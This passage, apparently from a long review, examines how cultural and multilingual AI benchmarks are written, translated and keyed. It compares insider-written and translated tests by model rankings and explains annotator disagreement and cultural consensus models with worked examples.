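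The team then tested whether the additions changed the measured bias of four language models. A model is given the statement that a Punjabi person bought a cake and has to determine whether it follows that an alcoholic person bought a cake. It doesn't, and a model that infers it is relying on a stereotype. The table shows how often each model made this mistake with stereotypes about Indian states and regions.

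| Model | Earlier lists only | Earlier lists plus SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| ELECTRA | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| XLNet | 7.5% | 16.0% |
| RoBERTa | 6.2% | 10.7% |

Every rate rose, and the models' order changed. BART looked the most biased of the four on the earlier lists but only third on the larger one, while XLNet moved from third to first. Dev and colleagues discuss the rise but not the new order. They give no margins of error, and the models are several generations old. They used only stereotypes among the 500 most frequent in the survey. Common stereotypes are more likely to appear in training data, so this choice may explain some of the increase.

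Indians also helped make the earlier lists, but as annotators who could only accept or reject pairs, not propose them. SPICE therefore mainly shows the effect of having insiders write the pairs instead of just checking them. Some of the 500 new terms would presumably have turned up no matter who asked the open question.

The students were Indian, but they were not insiders to every group in India. They wrote in English, 92.5 percent were between 18 and 24, and 6 percent belonged to the Scheduled Castes, the official term for the groups once called untouchable, who are about a sixth of the population. All 24 people who wrote that Gujaratis are business people were in western India. The survey did not reach the north-east, so the remark that north-easterners are "Chinese" came from students in other regions. Surveying outsiders is partly an advantage in a study of stereotypes, which mostly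 circulate outside the group they describe.

Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) apply the idea in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in *SAFARI*. They argue that written surveys work poorly there because many people lack reliable internet access and standard keyboards lack letters that some languages need. Local organisations interviewed 410 people by telephone, in each person's preferred language, and collected 3,534 stereotypes. The Swahili part of the dataset shares four identity terms with an earlier multilingual list that covered Kenya and adds 168 others.

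Verma and colleagues tested six recent models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the new stereotypes. The models endorsed between 19 and 36 percent of the Kenyan stereotypes in English. The team didn't run the same models on the earlier list, so SAFARI shows that local people supplied different items but not whether those items change how the models compare.

### What else changed along with the author

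In all these studies, the versions differed in something besides the author, and each difference could produce what looks like an effect of authorship.

Language is the hardest factor to separate from the author. GPT-4 Turbo wrote poor Sundanese, so a model might fail one of its Sundanese questions because of the wording. Language can change scores even when the authors stay the same. Claude Opus 4.5 endorsed 16 percent of SAFARI's Nigerian stereotypes in English and 30 percent in Hausa. Verma and colleagues suspect that models often fail to write sensibly in the local languages, so some of that difference may be unrelated to stereotypes. Except in Swahili, the interviewers wrote the answers down in English, and linguists later translated them back. The interviewers noticed that offensive remarks often sounded milder in English.

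The format of the questions can matter as much as who wrote them. Putri and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 100 of the human-written Indonesian questions without the answer options, and it got 75 percent right. With the options, it got about 90 percent. If insiders write open questions and outsiders write multiple-choice ones, the insiders' test will look harder for that reason alone.

In the Indonesian study, the human writers and GPT-4 Turbo received very different instructions. The human writers had a guide that asked for questions about daily life or about Indonesian and Sundanese culture, and they had corrections and a group meeting to learn from. GPT-4 Turbo had a short prompt that covered up to five concepts at once, asked for "commonsense" questions, and mentioned culture only when that was the name of the category. The question about what crackers are made of is a reasonable response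 to that prompt, so some of the missing cultural depth may be due to the prompt. The model also worked from an Indonesian annotator's list of concepts, so it didn't have to decide what Indonesian life includes, which is where outsiders are most likely to go wrong.

Pay varied even within a single study. Johnson and colleagues paid participants in Britain £75 and participants in India 500 rupees (less than £5) for workshops of around an hour. Local wages explain some of the difference, but the gap could still affect who takes part and how much effort they make. None of the studies varied pay deliberately.

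Filtering alone can create a difference between authors. *MSQA*, the factual benchmark in 11 languages, encourages writers to try each question on commercial AI models before submitting it. If native speakers drop the questions that models get right and outside authors don't, the native speakers' test will be harder even if both groups began with equally good questions. Filtering can also make people look more accurate, as it did with the discarded Javanese stories.

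The limited search also found no study in which human insiders and outsiders write items to the same specification. The studies that compare item writers directly use a language model as the outsider, and a model is a poor substitute for a foreign researcher. GPT-4 Turbo was probably trained on more text about Sundanese cooking than most foreigners will ever read, but a foreign researcher could go to Bandung and ask a cook. So it isn't clear whether human outsiders would do better or worse than the models.

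Such a study would be difficult to run because few outsiders can write in Hausa or Sundanese. Both groups could write in English, from the same definition, with the same topics, pay and number of questions, and the same translators could then translate everything into Hausa. Checkers could apply the same filter to every question without knowing who wrote it. Insiders would still be at a disadvantage because they would lose whatever they can say only in Hausa.

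## Model scores on natively written and translated benchmarks

Researchers have often compared tests first written in a language with tests translated into it, but they have not had human insiders and outsiders write the same test. More than half of the multilingual test material that Uppadhyay and colleagues counted was translated from English, so it matters whether translated tests lead to the same conclusions about models as natively written ones.

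Someone choosing between models cares mainly about how they rank. Suppose four models take an exam written in Sweden and an American exam translated into Swedish.

| Model | Swedish exam | Translated exam |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 70% |
| Q | 74% | 72% |
| R | 61% | 60% |
| S | 50% | 55% |

Four models make six pairs. Five pairs are in the same order on both exams, and one pair, P and Q, is reversed. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if translation lowered every model's score by 20 points.

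### Seven pairings in five languages

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings this way for 29 models in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The translated test was MMLU, an English-language set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to American law, machine-translated with DeepL. The study paired it with seven sets of questions first written in the five languages. Two of these sets come from *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of exam questions in 44 languages.

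| Native benchmark | Where the questions come from | Questions labelled culturally sensitive | Tau with translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance exam and licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists | 14% | 0.89 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | Official school exams | 45% | 0.88 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 69% | 0.87 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Quizzes from the public broadcaster | 86% | 0.85 |
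| DanishCitizenTest | Official citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 17% | 0.72 |
| SwedishFacts | Questions about Swedish people and events | 98% | 0.51 |

A culturally sensitive question is, roughly, one that requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. GPT-5.2 labelled the questions, and its labels matched the majority label of three native-speaking annotators on 91 percent of a 500-question sample.

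The 29 models make 406 pairs. At a tau of 0.89, the two tests rank about 22 of those pairs in opposite orders, and at 0.51 about 100. The share of culturally sensitive questions doesn't predict tau well. The Norwegian quiz is full of local questions and still ranks models much as translated MMLU does, while the Estonian part of INCLUDE has few local questions and agrees less with translated MMLU. Thellmann and colleagues suspect that the Estonian part, with 224 questions, is too small to rank 29 models reliably.

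The high taus are less reassuring than they look because the models vary so much in size, from under one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 123 billion. Thellmann and colleagues sorted them into four size groups, and 315 of the 406 pairs consist of models from different groups. If the larger model won every such comparison and the rest were decided at random, tau would be about 0.78. Agreement is also weaker among the top models. The same five models scored best on the Swedish exams and on translated MMLU, but only one was in the top three on both. The top three did not match in any of the seven pairings. A company choosing between the leading models would often pick a different one depending on the test.

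### What the translated score adds

Since strong models do well on almost any test, Thellmann and colleagues asked whether the translated score says anything about the native score that one couldn't guess anyway. They first predicted each model's native score from its size and its result on Belebele, a reading comprehension test in the same language:

*native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score*

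Then they added the translated MMLU score as a third predictor and checked how much the prediction improved. The table shows how much of the variation in native scores each version explains. The last numerical column shows the improvement as a share of the variation the first version left unexplained.

| Native benchmark | Size and reading | Plus translated MMLU | Share of the remainder explained | Evidence that it adds something |
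|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 85.6% | 98.4% | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 89.0% | 96.5% | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 93.4% | 97.5% | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 95.4% | 97.9% | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 81.8% | 87.7% | 32% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95.1% | 96.0% | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 35.3% | 38.8% | 5% | None |

Thellmann and colleagues called a result robust if the improvement was statistically significant, if the translated score kept a clearly positive effect when they resampled the 29 models, and if the improvement stayed significant whichever of the 17 model families they left out. The Danish result lost significance when they left out any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost it when they left out Qwen.

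Nearly all the questions on the Danish citizenship test are about Denmark, yet a model's size and its ability to read Danish account for 95 percent of the variation in scores. Translated MMLU scores explain little more, partly because only 5 percent of the variation is left to explain.

The SwedishFacts result looks like the clearest sign that a translated test misses local knowledge, but the low agreement could come from the Swedish content, the open format, or both. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven in which a model has to produce the answer instead of picking it from a list. A model can recognise a name in a list that it couldn't have recalled, and seeing the options raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the Indonesian questions.

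Thellmann and colleagues give one reason to think the content is responsible. Among the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the translated score tends to add less as the share of culturally sensitive questions rises, and SwedishFacts roughly fits that trend. But with only six points, the trend isn't statistically significant. Settling the question would take a multiple-choice test of Swedish facts or an open-ended test of general facts. The finding also rests on 29 models, too few to rule out a modest link.

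All of this evidence is from tests in well-documented European languages with good translation software. Where the software is poor, as it was for Sundanese, a translated test could have problems that did not arise in Swedish.

### Large changes in single languages

Hausa speakers care more about whether a model works in Hausa than about its rank, and the origin of the questions matters more for judging how well it works than for ranking it. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built *MultiLoKo*, a benchmark of 31 languages, at Meta. They took paragraphs from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, dropped topics that annotators judged to be known worldwide, and had native speakers write 500 short-answer questions per language. They then commissioned human translations of the English questions into the other 30 languages. A model tested in Bengali therefore answers questions about topics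 that Bengali speakers look up and topics that English speakers look up.

The locality effect is a model's score on the local questions minus its score on the translated ones. The paper also defines it the other way round, but its published averages match its reported ranking only under this definition. Averaged over the languages, the effect was less than one point for the three best models. In individual languages it was large, with GPT-4o scoring 22 points lower on the local questions in one language and 14 points higher in another. With 250 questions of each kind per language, chance would typically produce differences of about four points.

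The 11 models nevertheless ranked in the same order on both sets. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be good enough for comparing models on average, but not for judging a model's performance in a particular language or deciding which languages need work. The ranking is based on scores averaged over 30 languages, where gains in one can cancel losses in another, so the ranking in Bengali alone might not be the same on both sets.

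Tagalog was the second easiest language in MultiLoKo, ahead of many languages that have far more text online. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the people who wrote the Tagalog questions wrote easier ones. All the writers were native speakers, so if the suspicion is right, the difference in scores came from individual writers' habits rather than from whether they belonged to the language community.

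*Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, has the same problem on a larger scale. For one half, contributors wrote or collected questions in their own languages. The other half consists of about 100 English questions that software translated and native speakers corrected. The best model's accuracy fell from 92 percent on the translated half to 72 percent on the native half in Lingala, and from 95 to 76 percent in Plateau Malagasy. *Global PIQA* interprets this as a sign that the models' language skills are stronger than their cultural knowledge. But in Isoko, a language of southern Nigeria, accuracy rose from 60 to 96 percent. Part of that rise comes from the question format, because the native questions have two options and the translated ones have four, so guessing earns 50 percent on the native half and 25 percent on the translated half. The falls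 in the other two languages are more striking because they occurred despite this advantage. Still, each language's native half has its own authors and only 100 questions, and its difficulty varies considerably between languages.

Onohara, Miyai and colleagues (2024), in *JMMMU*, report a similar gap within one language. Their Japanese test combines images and text, and some models did well on its translated questions but badly on its new questions about Japanese culture. The translated questions cover subjects such as mathematics, so the two sets differ in subject as well as origin.

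### American culture in 42 languages

In another well-known study, cultural questions seem to reorder models. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators mark which of 2,850 MMLU questions require cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, and the annotators marked 28 percent. The team then tested 14 models on the marked and unmarked questions in 42 languages, and compared each ranking with the one on all 2,850. On average, there were 5.7 changes of rank per language on the marked questions and 3.4 on the unmarked ones.

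However, both groups of questions are translations of the same English test, so the comparison doesn't include questions written by local authors. Among the marked questions tied to a single culture, 86.5 percent concerned Western culture and 1.1 percent African culture. A high score on these questions in Hausa therefore mostly shows that a model can answer questions about Western culture in Hausa.

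The two groups also differ in subject and size. More than half of the marked questions are in the humanities and 3 percent are in science, technology and mathematics, while for the unmarked questions the shares are a tenth and 45 percent. A model that is better at history than physics would rank higher on the marked group for that reason alone. The marked group is also much smaller, at 792 questions against 2,058, which makes its ranking noisier and less like the ranking on the full set. Singh and colleagues partly addressed the size difference with a smaller version that has 200 questions of each kind, and report that the culturally sensitive half was still less stable.

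Thellmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with their 29 models in six languages, including English, using equal numbers of marked and unmarked questions. The two rankings agreed at a tau of 0.91 to 0.94. The two studies may have found similar amounts of change in the rankings and described them differently. Singh and colleagues' models moved a total of 7.3 places per language on the marked questions, which among 14 models corresponds to a tau between 0.84 and 0.92.

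### Agreement with users

Evaluators need an external criterion to judge which of two tests is right, and they usually use the ratings that Chatbot Arena calculates from its users' votes. Wu and colleagues ranked 30 models by their Arena ratings at the end of 2024 and by their scores on several benchmarks. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, runs from −1 to 1 but is based on the distances between ranks. Their main result was a correlation with human judgments of 0.68 for localized benchmarks and 0.47 for translated ones.

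The 0.68 correlation comes from one benchmark in one language, CMMLU, which consists of Chinese exam questions. The 0.47 is for MMLU machine-translated into Chinese, and the correlation for the Chinese part of Global MMLU was about the same, at 0.49. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.85, and one of 0.47 with a true value between about 0.15 and 0.7. Because both benchmarks ranked the same models, the difference is somewhat more certain than the overlap between these ranges suggests, but it is weak evidence for a general rule.

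Other results in the same table suggest the opposite. Scores on a science test translated into Chinese with Google Translate correlated with the ratings at 0.82, and scores on a translated set of school mathematics problems at 0.86, both higher than for the native Chinese exam. A test's subject mattered more for agreement with users than where it was first written. Wu and colleagues also didn't control for the models' general ability, as Thellmann and colleagues point out, so some of each correlation reflects only that strong models do well across tests.

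In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found a correlation of −0.26 between INCLUDE scores and ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), very different from Wu and colleagues' 0.68. They used only models of similar strength, so that differences in size wouldn't produce a spurious correlation. This improves on the earlier comparison, but it left only three models, each in two versions, with and without extended reasoning. With six data points, −0.26 is compatible with anything from about −0.9 to 0.7, a range that includes the earlier figure. INCLUDE's agreement with users is therefore unproven among leading models, but this result doesn't show that it is poor.

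Skorobogat and colleagues also found that INCLUDE scores correlated at 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard English knowledge test. They reviewed one model's mistakes on INCLUDE, and over 96 percent of those in Bengali and Chinese were wrong facts rather than misunderstood questions. They consider this a fault because they want a test of how well models use a language. But wrong facts are exactly the mistakes a test should catch if it is meant to show whether a model has learned Greek traffic law. To measure language use, the team proposes a test in which a model translates a text out of English and back, and a judge compares the result with the original. Its results correlated with user ratings at 0.94, on the same few models.

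Arena votes are a doubtful measure of cultural competence. Wu and colleagues sorted chatbot requests in six languages, some of them from the Arena, and found that writing tasks made up 30 to 45 percent. A model can win votes on such tasks, for example by drafting a pleasant email, without knowing anything about the reader's country.

### Exams written by the state

The natively written benchmarks in these studies mostly come from institutions. Education authorities and licensing bodies write exams, the Danish state sets the citizenship test, and a national broadcaster writes the Norwegian quiz. INCLUDE gathers questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries, including driving tests and medical licences, and adds questions from earlier benchmarks. Native speakers found the exams and corrected mistakes made by the software that extracted the questions. Examiners who did not know about the benchmark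 had chosen the topics and set the answer keys. About a third of the questions are in subjects such as physics, where the right answer is the same in every country.

Examiners are usually insiders who live in the country and speak its language, but they write for an institution with its own purposes. Denmark's citizenship test, for example, covers what the state wants newcomers to know. A Somali family in Aarhus or a Greenlander in Copenhagen might find it more useful to know how to get a flat or deal with the job centre. Similarly, 30 percent of the questions in Exam-ET come from exams in Estonian as a second language. Many of the pupils who sit these exams grow up speaking Russian at home, but the state decides what they should be able to do. An evaluator would learn little about how well a model serves Russian speakers in Estonia from knowing that Estonians wrote the test.

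These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether it matters that members of a community write the questions. The results don't divide neatly even by whether the questions were written in Sweden or the United States. Skolprov and SwedishFacts are both Swedish, but of all the benchmarks in the study, Skolprov agrees best with translated MMLU, which is American, and SwedishFacts agrees worst. Thellmann and colleagues pooled the two Swedish benchmarks and separated the culturally sensitive questions from the rest. This split the questions almost exactly by benchmark, and the model rankings on the two sets agreed at a tau of only 0.63. The two Swedish tests thus ranked the models less alike than Skolprov and translated MMLU did, so the cause must be the content of the questions or the way they are posed.

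The results do support writing new questions to test local knowledge, because, as Thellmann and colleagues note, a translation can't add content that the original lacks. MMLU, for example, has no questions about Swedish television presenters, so its translations don't either. But an American with access to Swedish newspapers could write some, and these comparisons don't show whether those questions would rank models differently from a Swede's. They also don't show whether a Swede from a Sami village would ask about the same presenters or choose a different subject.

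A study in Estonia could test part of this. Russian-speaking residents of Narva, on the eastern border, could write multiple-choice questions in Estonian that follow the syllabus of the official social studies exam. The same 29 models could then be tested on these questions and the state's. The language, subject and format would be the same, and only who chose what to ask would differ.

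## Annotation disagreement: who decides the correct answer

Residents of Narva who wrote exam questions would also have to supply the answers. They could look up the answer to a question about the Estonian parliament, but they would have to ask people what a guest should bring to a birthday party in Narva, and the answers would differ.

### How several labels become one key

Benchmark makers usually have several people, called annotators, answer or label each item separately, and then take the most common answer. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) did this with 1,580 English social media posts. Five people from each of five countries marked each post as hateful or not, and the majority vote among a country's five annotators decided that country's label.

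A majority-vote label doesn't record how close the vote was. If five annotators label each post, a post that all five call hateful gets the same label as one that only three do. A model loses as many marks for giving the minority's answer on the second post as for contradicting all five annotators on the first.

A majority vote also hides which group was outvoted. Suppose 30 percent of a town belongs to a small church and the rest to a larger one, and the two churches give different answers to a hundred questions. If an evaluator picks five new people at random for each question, members of the smaller church will be in the majority on about 16 of them. The answer key will then follow the larger church on about 84 questions and the smaller one on about 16, so a model that knows either church's customs perfectly will lose marks.

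### Comparing groups of annotators

Lee and colleagues' 1,061 annotators came from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The labels of all five countries matched on 56.2 percent of the posts. Nationality may not explain all of this disagreement, because people also disagree with their compatriots. Lee and colleagues therefore drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring nationality, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups' majority labels matched on about 81 percent of posts, compared with an average of 78.8 percent for pairs of countries.

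Nationality therefore adds only about two points to the 19 points of disagreement that random groups show. If random groups' disagreements were spread over the posts in the same pattern, five random groups would all agree on roughly 60 percent, not far above the five countries' 56.2 percent. The effect is larger for some pairs of countries. Singapore and South Africa matched on only 74.0 percent of posts, while Australia and Britain matched on 83.7 percent, more than random groups did. Some of the variation between countries may come from recruitment, because the American and Singaporean annotators each came from a different online platform than the annotators from the other three countries.

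Even so, the choice of country changed how models compared. The table shows how often five models from 2023 or earlier matched two of the keys.

| Model | American key | Singaporean key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| OPT | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| Orca 2 | 69.1% | 68.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 67.5% | 68.2% |

GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by ten points when scored against American labels, but by less than three against Singaporean labels. OPT ranks third on the American labels and last on the Singaporean ones. Singaporean annotators agreed with one another less than Americans did, which could make their labels harder to match. But even on posts where all of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 matched 87 percent of the Singaporean labels and 95 percent of the American ones.

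The Singaporeans who set Singapore's answer key may not have included members of the group a post attacks. One post complains that Malays act "holier than thou". Most of the Australian and British annotators called it hateful, but most of the Singaporeans did not. About one Singaporean in seven is Malay, so nearly half of all random panels of five Singaporeans would include no Malays.

*SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) compared annotators who share an origin but live in different places. Language models generated stereotypes about nationalities, and three people living in the region concerned marked whether each was a common opinion. Three people who identified with a group from that region but lived in North America did the same for the most distinctive stereotypes. A stereotype counted as known to a group if at least two of the group's three annotators recognised it. In each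 of seven regions, at least a tenth of the stereotypes were known only to the group in North America, and at least a tenth were known to both groups.

All three annotators in North America recognised the stereotype that Indians smell bad, and none in South Asia did. Both groups may be right, since an Indian in Toronto hears what Canadians say about Indians. The two groups were reporting on different societies, so an evaluator has to decide which society the benchmark is about.

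However, three people are a small sample of a region, and the residents often disagreed among themselves. Of the proposed stereotypes, 7,750 were recognised by at least one resident, but only 1,171 by all three. Two panels of residents might also have differed a good deal. Jha and colleagues compare residents only with the people in North America, and have no baseline of random groups like the one Lee and colleagues used.

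The largest of these comparisons, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), had 4,309 annotators in 21 countries rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ran from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across them. Agreement was low partly by design, because half the comments came from a pool that earlier annotators had found contentious.

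The annotators also answered a questionnaire about their moral values, and Davani and colleagues sorted them into six groups with similar answers. Agreement within one group was 0.18, higher than within any region, but within another it was only 0.07. People's values can therefore predict better than their region whether they will agree on what is offensive. Davani and colleagues state that they don't consider any cultural group's labels more correct than another's.

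One comparison found that insiders and outsiders rejected labels at almost the same rate. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, labeled by the households that took them. In a first round, annotators disputed the labels of 2,476 images. Then 79 people from six countries gave 12,507 judgments on these images. Annotators from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49.1 percent of the time, and annotators from elsewhere 46.8 percent.

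Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in perception aren't a significant source of variation in the labels, which is plausible for toothbrushes and roofs because they look much the same to everyone. But the two groups could have rejected pictures at similar rates without rejecting the same ones. The regions elsewhere in the study are as broad as Asia and Africa, so a person in Lagos may have counted as local to a kitchen in Nairobi. The household that owned the object is more of an insider than either group, and annotators from its own region rejected its word for the object about half the time.

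### Insiders who disagree

Newer work has looked more closely at disagreement within a single community. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 Indians, five from each of five regions, 611 questions about everyday life. A region got an answer key for a question only if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent answers, which happened for 1,630 of the 3,055 combinations of region and question. In nearly half the cases, too few participants agreed to establish a local answer, even though they had all lived in the same region for most of their lives.

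The best-known figure from this study is that only 39.4 percent of questions had the same answer across India. That is 52 of the 132 questions on which all five regions had an answer. The criterion for a match was strict, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers about festive clothing. The answer key lists jewellery as the most common gift to new parents in the north and bangles in the south, although bangles are jewellery. Other differences are clearly real, such as the harvest festival game, which is jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, in the south and kite flying in central India. Whoever judges whether two answers are the same influences how divided a community looks.

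*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) tests whether models' replies suit Arab culture. Native Arabic speakers rated replies from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate), and each of the 50 replies with the widest spread of ratings received both a 1 and a 5. A reply about whether a man may marry two women at the same time got two 1s and a 5, mainly because the annotators differed in how strictly they applied Islamic law. Averaging those ratings would give 2.3, an opinion none of the three held. Because these 50 were the most contested replies, they don't show how common such splits are.

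Reclaimed slurs are a harder test, since the people a word insults are best placed to say when it isn't an insult. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women now use among themselves. Members of these communities labelled 100 posts for each word, judging, for example, whether the use was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report it. Average agreement was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 for the three words, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest on whether a use was derogatory, but reached only 0.33.

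The posts came without their authors' identities or the surrounding conversation, which explains some of the disagreement. When one post mentioned women wanting "a lemonade moment", one reader saw a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Differences in upbringing and personal history also came up as reasons in interviews with seven of the annotators.

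Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community isn't enough to make someone's labels a reliable standard. Their study had only 21 annotators, who were recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers and received no training. No outsiders labelled the posts, so the study can't show whether outsiders would have agreed more or come closer to what the communities think. Disagreement extends beyond slurs, as participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops disagreed on 33 percent of the images of objects from their own lives.

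"The insider answer" can therefore mean several things, depending on why insiders differ. Some may know a custom while others are guessing, in which case there is a right answer and the evaluator should listen to those who know it. Two villages may have different customs, so each answer is right in its own village. People may hold different opinions, as they do about polygamy. Or the question may be vague, and people may have interpreted it differently.

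Asking annotators for their reasons helps distinguish these cases. *CulturalFrames* (2025), a study of how well generated images meet cultural expectations, collected a written explanation with every score. Some annotators noticed the same fault but disagreed about its severity, while others noticed different faults in the same image. An evaluator who has only the answers needs a statistical model to separate annotators who know from those who guess.

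### Estimating knowledge without a key

Anthropologists have long faced this problem, because a fieldworker may know neither the right answers nor which informants know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, solved it by measuring how often informants agree, since those who know the answers will nearly always agree with each other and those who are guessing will agree only by chance.

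In their model, each person has a competence *D*, the probability of knowing the answer to any given question. A person who doesn't know picks one of the *L* options at random. Two people *i* and *j* give the same answer if both know it, which has probability *DiDj*. They also match if one knows it and the other guesses right, with probability *Di*(1 − *Dj*)/*L* + *Dj*(1 − *Di*)/*L*, or if neither knows and both guess the same option, with probability (1 − *Di*)(1 − *Dj*)/*L*. Added together, these simplify to:

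*expected agreement = DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/L*

The evaluator can count how often two people agree, so she solves the formula for the product of their competences:

*DiDj = (L × agreement − 1)/(L − 1)*

Suppose Ada, Emeka and Ngozi answer a long list of questions with four options each.

| Pair | Share of answers that match | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Emeka | 0.70 | (4 × 0.70 − 1)/3 = 0.60 |
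| Ada and Ngozi | 0.61 | (4 × 0.61 − 1)/3 = 0.48 |
| Emeka and Ngozi | 0.5875 | (4 × 0.5875 − 1)/3 = 0.45 |

Multiplying the two products that include Ada and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of her competence: 0.60 × 0.48 / 0.45 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.80. Emeka's is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and Ngozi's is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers. With more than three people there are more equations than unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that fit them best.

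The evaluator can then weight people's answers by their competence. If Ada chooses A and the other two choose B, B has about an 83 percent chance of being right, so the evaluator would accept B. But if Ada's competence were 0.95 and the others' 0.30, the odds with the same votes would be about ten to one in favour of Ada's answer.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. Competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It failed on the claim that Burton was the star of the film *Spartacus*. Most students believed this, but the star was Kirk Douglas, and no method based on agreement can detect a mistake that most people share.

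They also calculated how many informants an answer key needs. Determining the answers to 95 percent of true-or-false questions with 99 percent confidence takes nine people if their average competence is 0.7, and 23 if it is 0.5. Benchmarks that use three or five annotators per item therefore depend on finding people who know the subject well.

### When there are two answers

The model assumes that everyone in the sample shares one set of correct answers, an assumption Romney and colleagues call "common truth". It also assumes that people answer independently and that the questions are about equally difficult. Small violations of equal difficulty do little harm, but a violation of common truth can do a great deal.

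Suppose instead that Ada and Emeka live in Imo, Ngozi lives in Ebonyi, and each knows their own state's customs with a competence of 0.80. The two states' customs differ on half the questions. Ada and Emeka will match on 73 percent of the questions. Ada and Ngozi will match on 73 percent of the questions where the customs are the same, but on only 9 percent of the questions where they differ, because there they can match only if at least one of them guesses. Overall, Ada and Ngozi match on 41 percent of the questions, and so do Emeka and Ngozi.

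The formula gives products of 0.64, 0.21 and 0.21 for these figures. Ada and Emeka's competence is again estimated at 0.80, but Ngozi's is estimated at 0.27. She knows as much as they do, but the calculation rates her as nearly ignorant because she knows something different. The weighted key will match Imo's answers on almost every question where the states differ.

Romney and colleagues have a check for this. If everyone shares one set of answers, a single factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement, several times as much as the next factor, and everyone should score positively on it. In the invented case, a larger sample of 20 people from Imo and five from Ebonyi might still pass. The first factor would be about five times as large as the second and everyone would score positively on it, much as in the students' test, but the five from Ebonyi would still look ignorant. The check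 reveals two groups more reliably when they are similar in size or disagree on more questions.

It did detect a lack of consensus in Guatemala, where Weller had asked townswomen about 27 diseases. The first factor explained 69 percent of the variation in answers about whether each disease was contagious, and the second explained 8 percent. The first two factors explained 23 and 20 percent of the variation in answers about whether a disease needed a hot or a cold remedy, and many women scored negatively on the first. Romney and colleagues concluded that the women did not share a coherent set of beliefs about remedies.

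*Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) reanalysed the same answers with a method that allows several answer keys and estimates their number from the data. The reanalysis found one key for contagion and two for remedies. The groups largely agreed on the remedies for 13 of the diseases. For the other 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, and the other group did the reverse. There were therefore two opposite, fairly consistent answers where there had appeared to be none. The split was related to the women's age and number of children. The sample was small, so the finding would need to be confirmed in a second one.

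*Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) later extended the consensus model so that subgroups can have their own answer keys when people respond on a graded scale.

### Four ways of handling a contested item

Suppose ten residents answer a question, and six say A and four say B. An evaluator could score two models that answer A and B in any of these ways:

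| Method | Model that answers A | Model that answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority key | Full mark | No mark |
| A key for each group, if the six and the four belong to different groups | Right for the first group only | Right for the second group only |
| Distribution of answers, with credit for the share who agree | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dropping the item | Not scored | Not scored |

A majority key suits questions of fact, where the four dissenters are probably mistaken. On questions of opinion, it gives full marks to a model that represents everyone in a country as agreeing, and some models come close to doing so. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten language models answer World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries would, then applied the consensus model to the results. On religious values, the language models' consensus matched the people's on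 80 percent of questions in the five less ethnically diverse countries and on all of them in the five more diverse ones. But the models agreed with one another more strongly than the people did.

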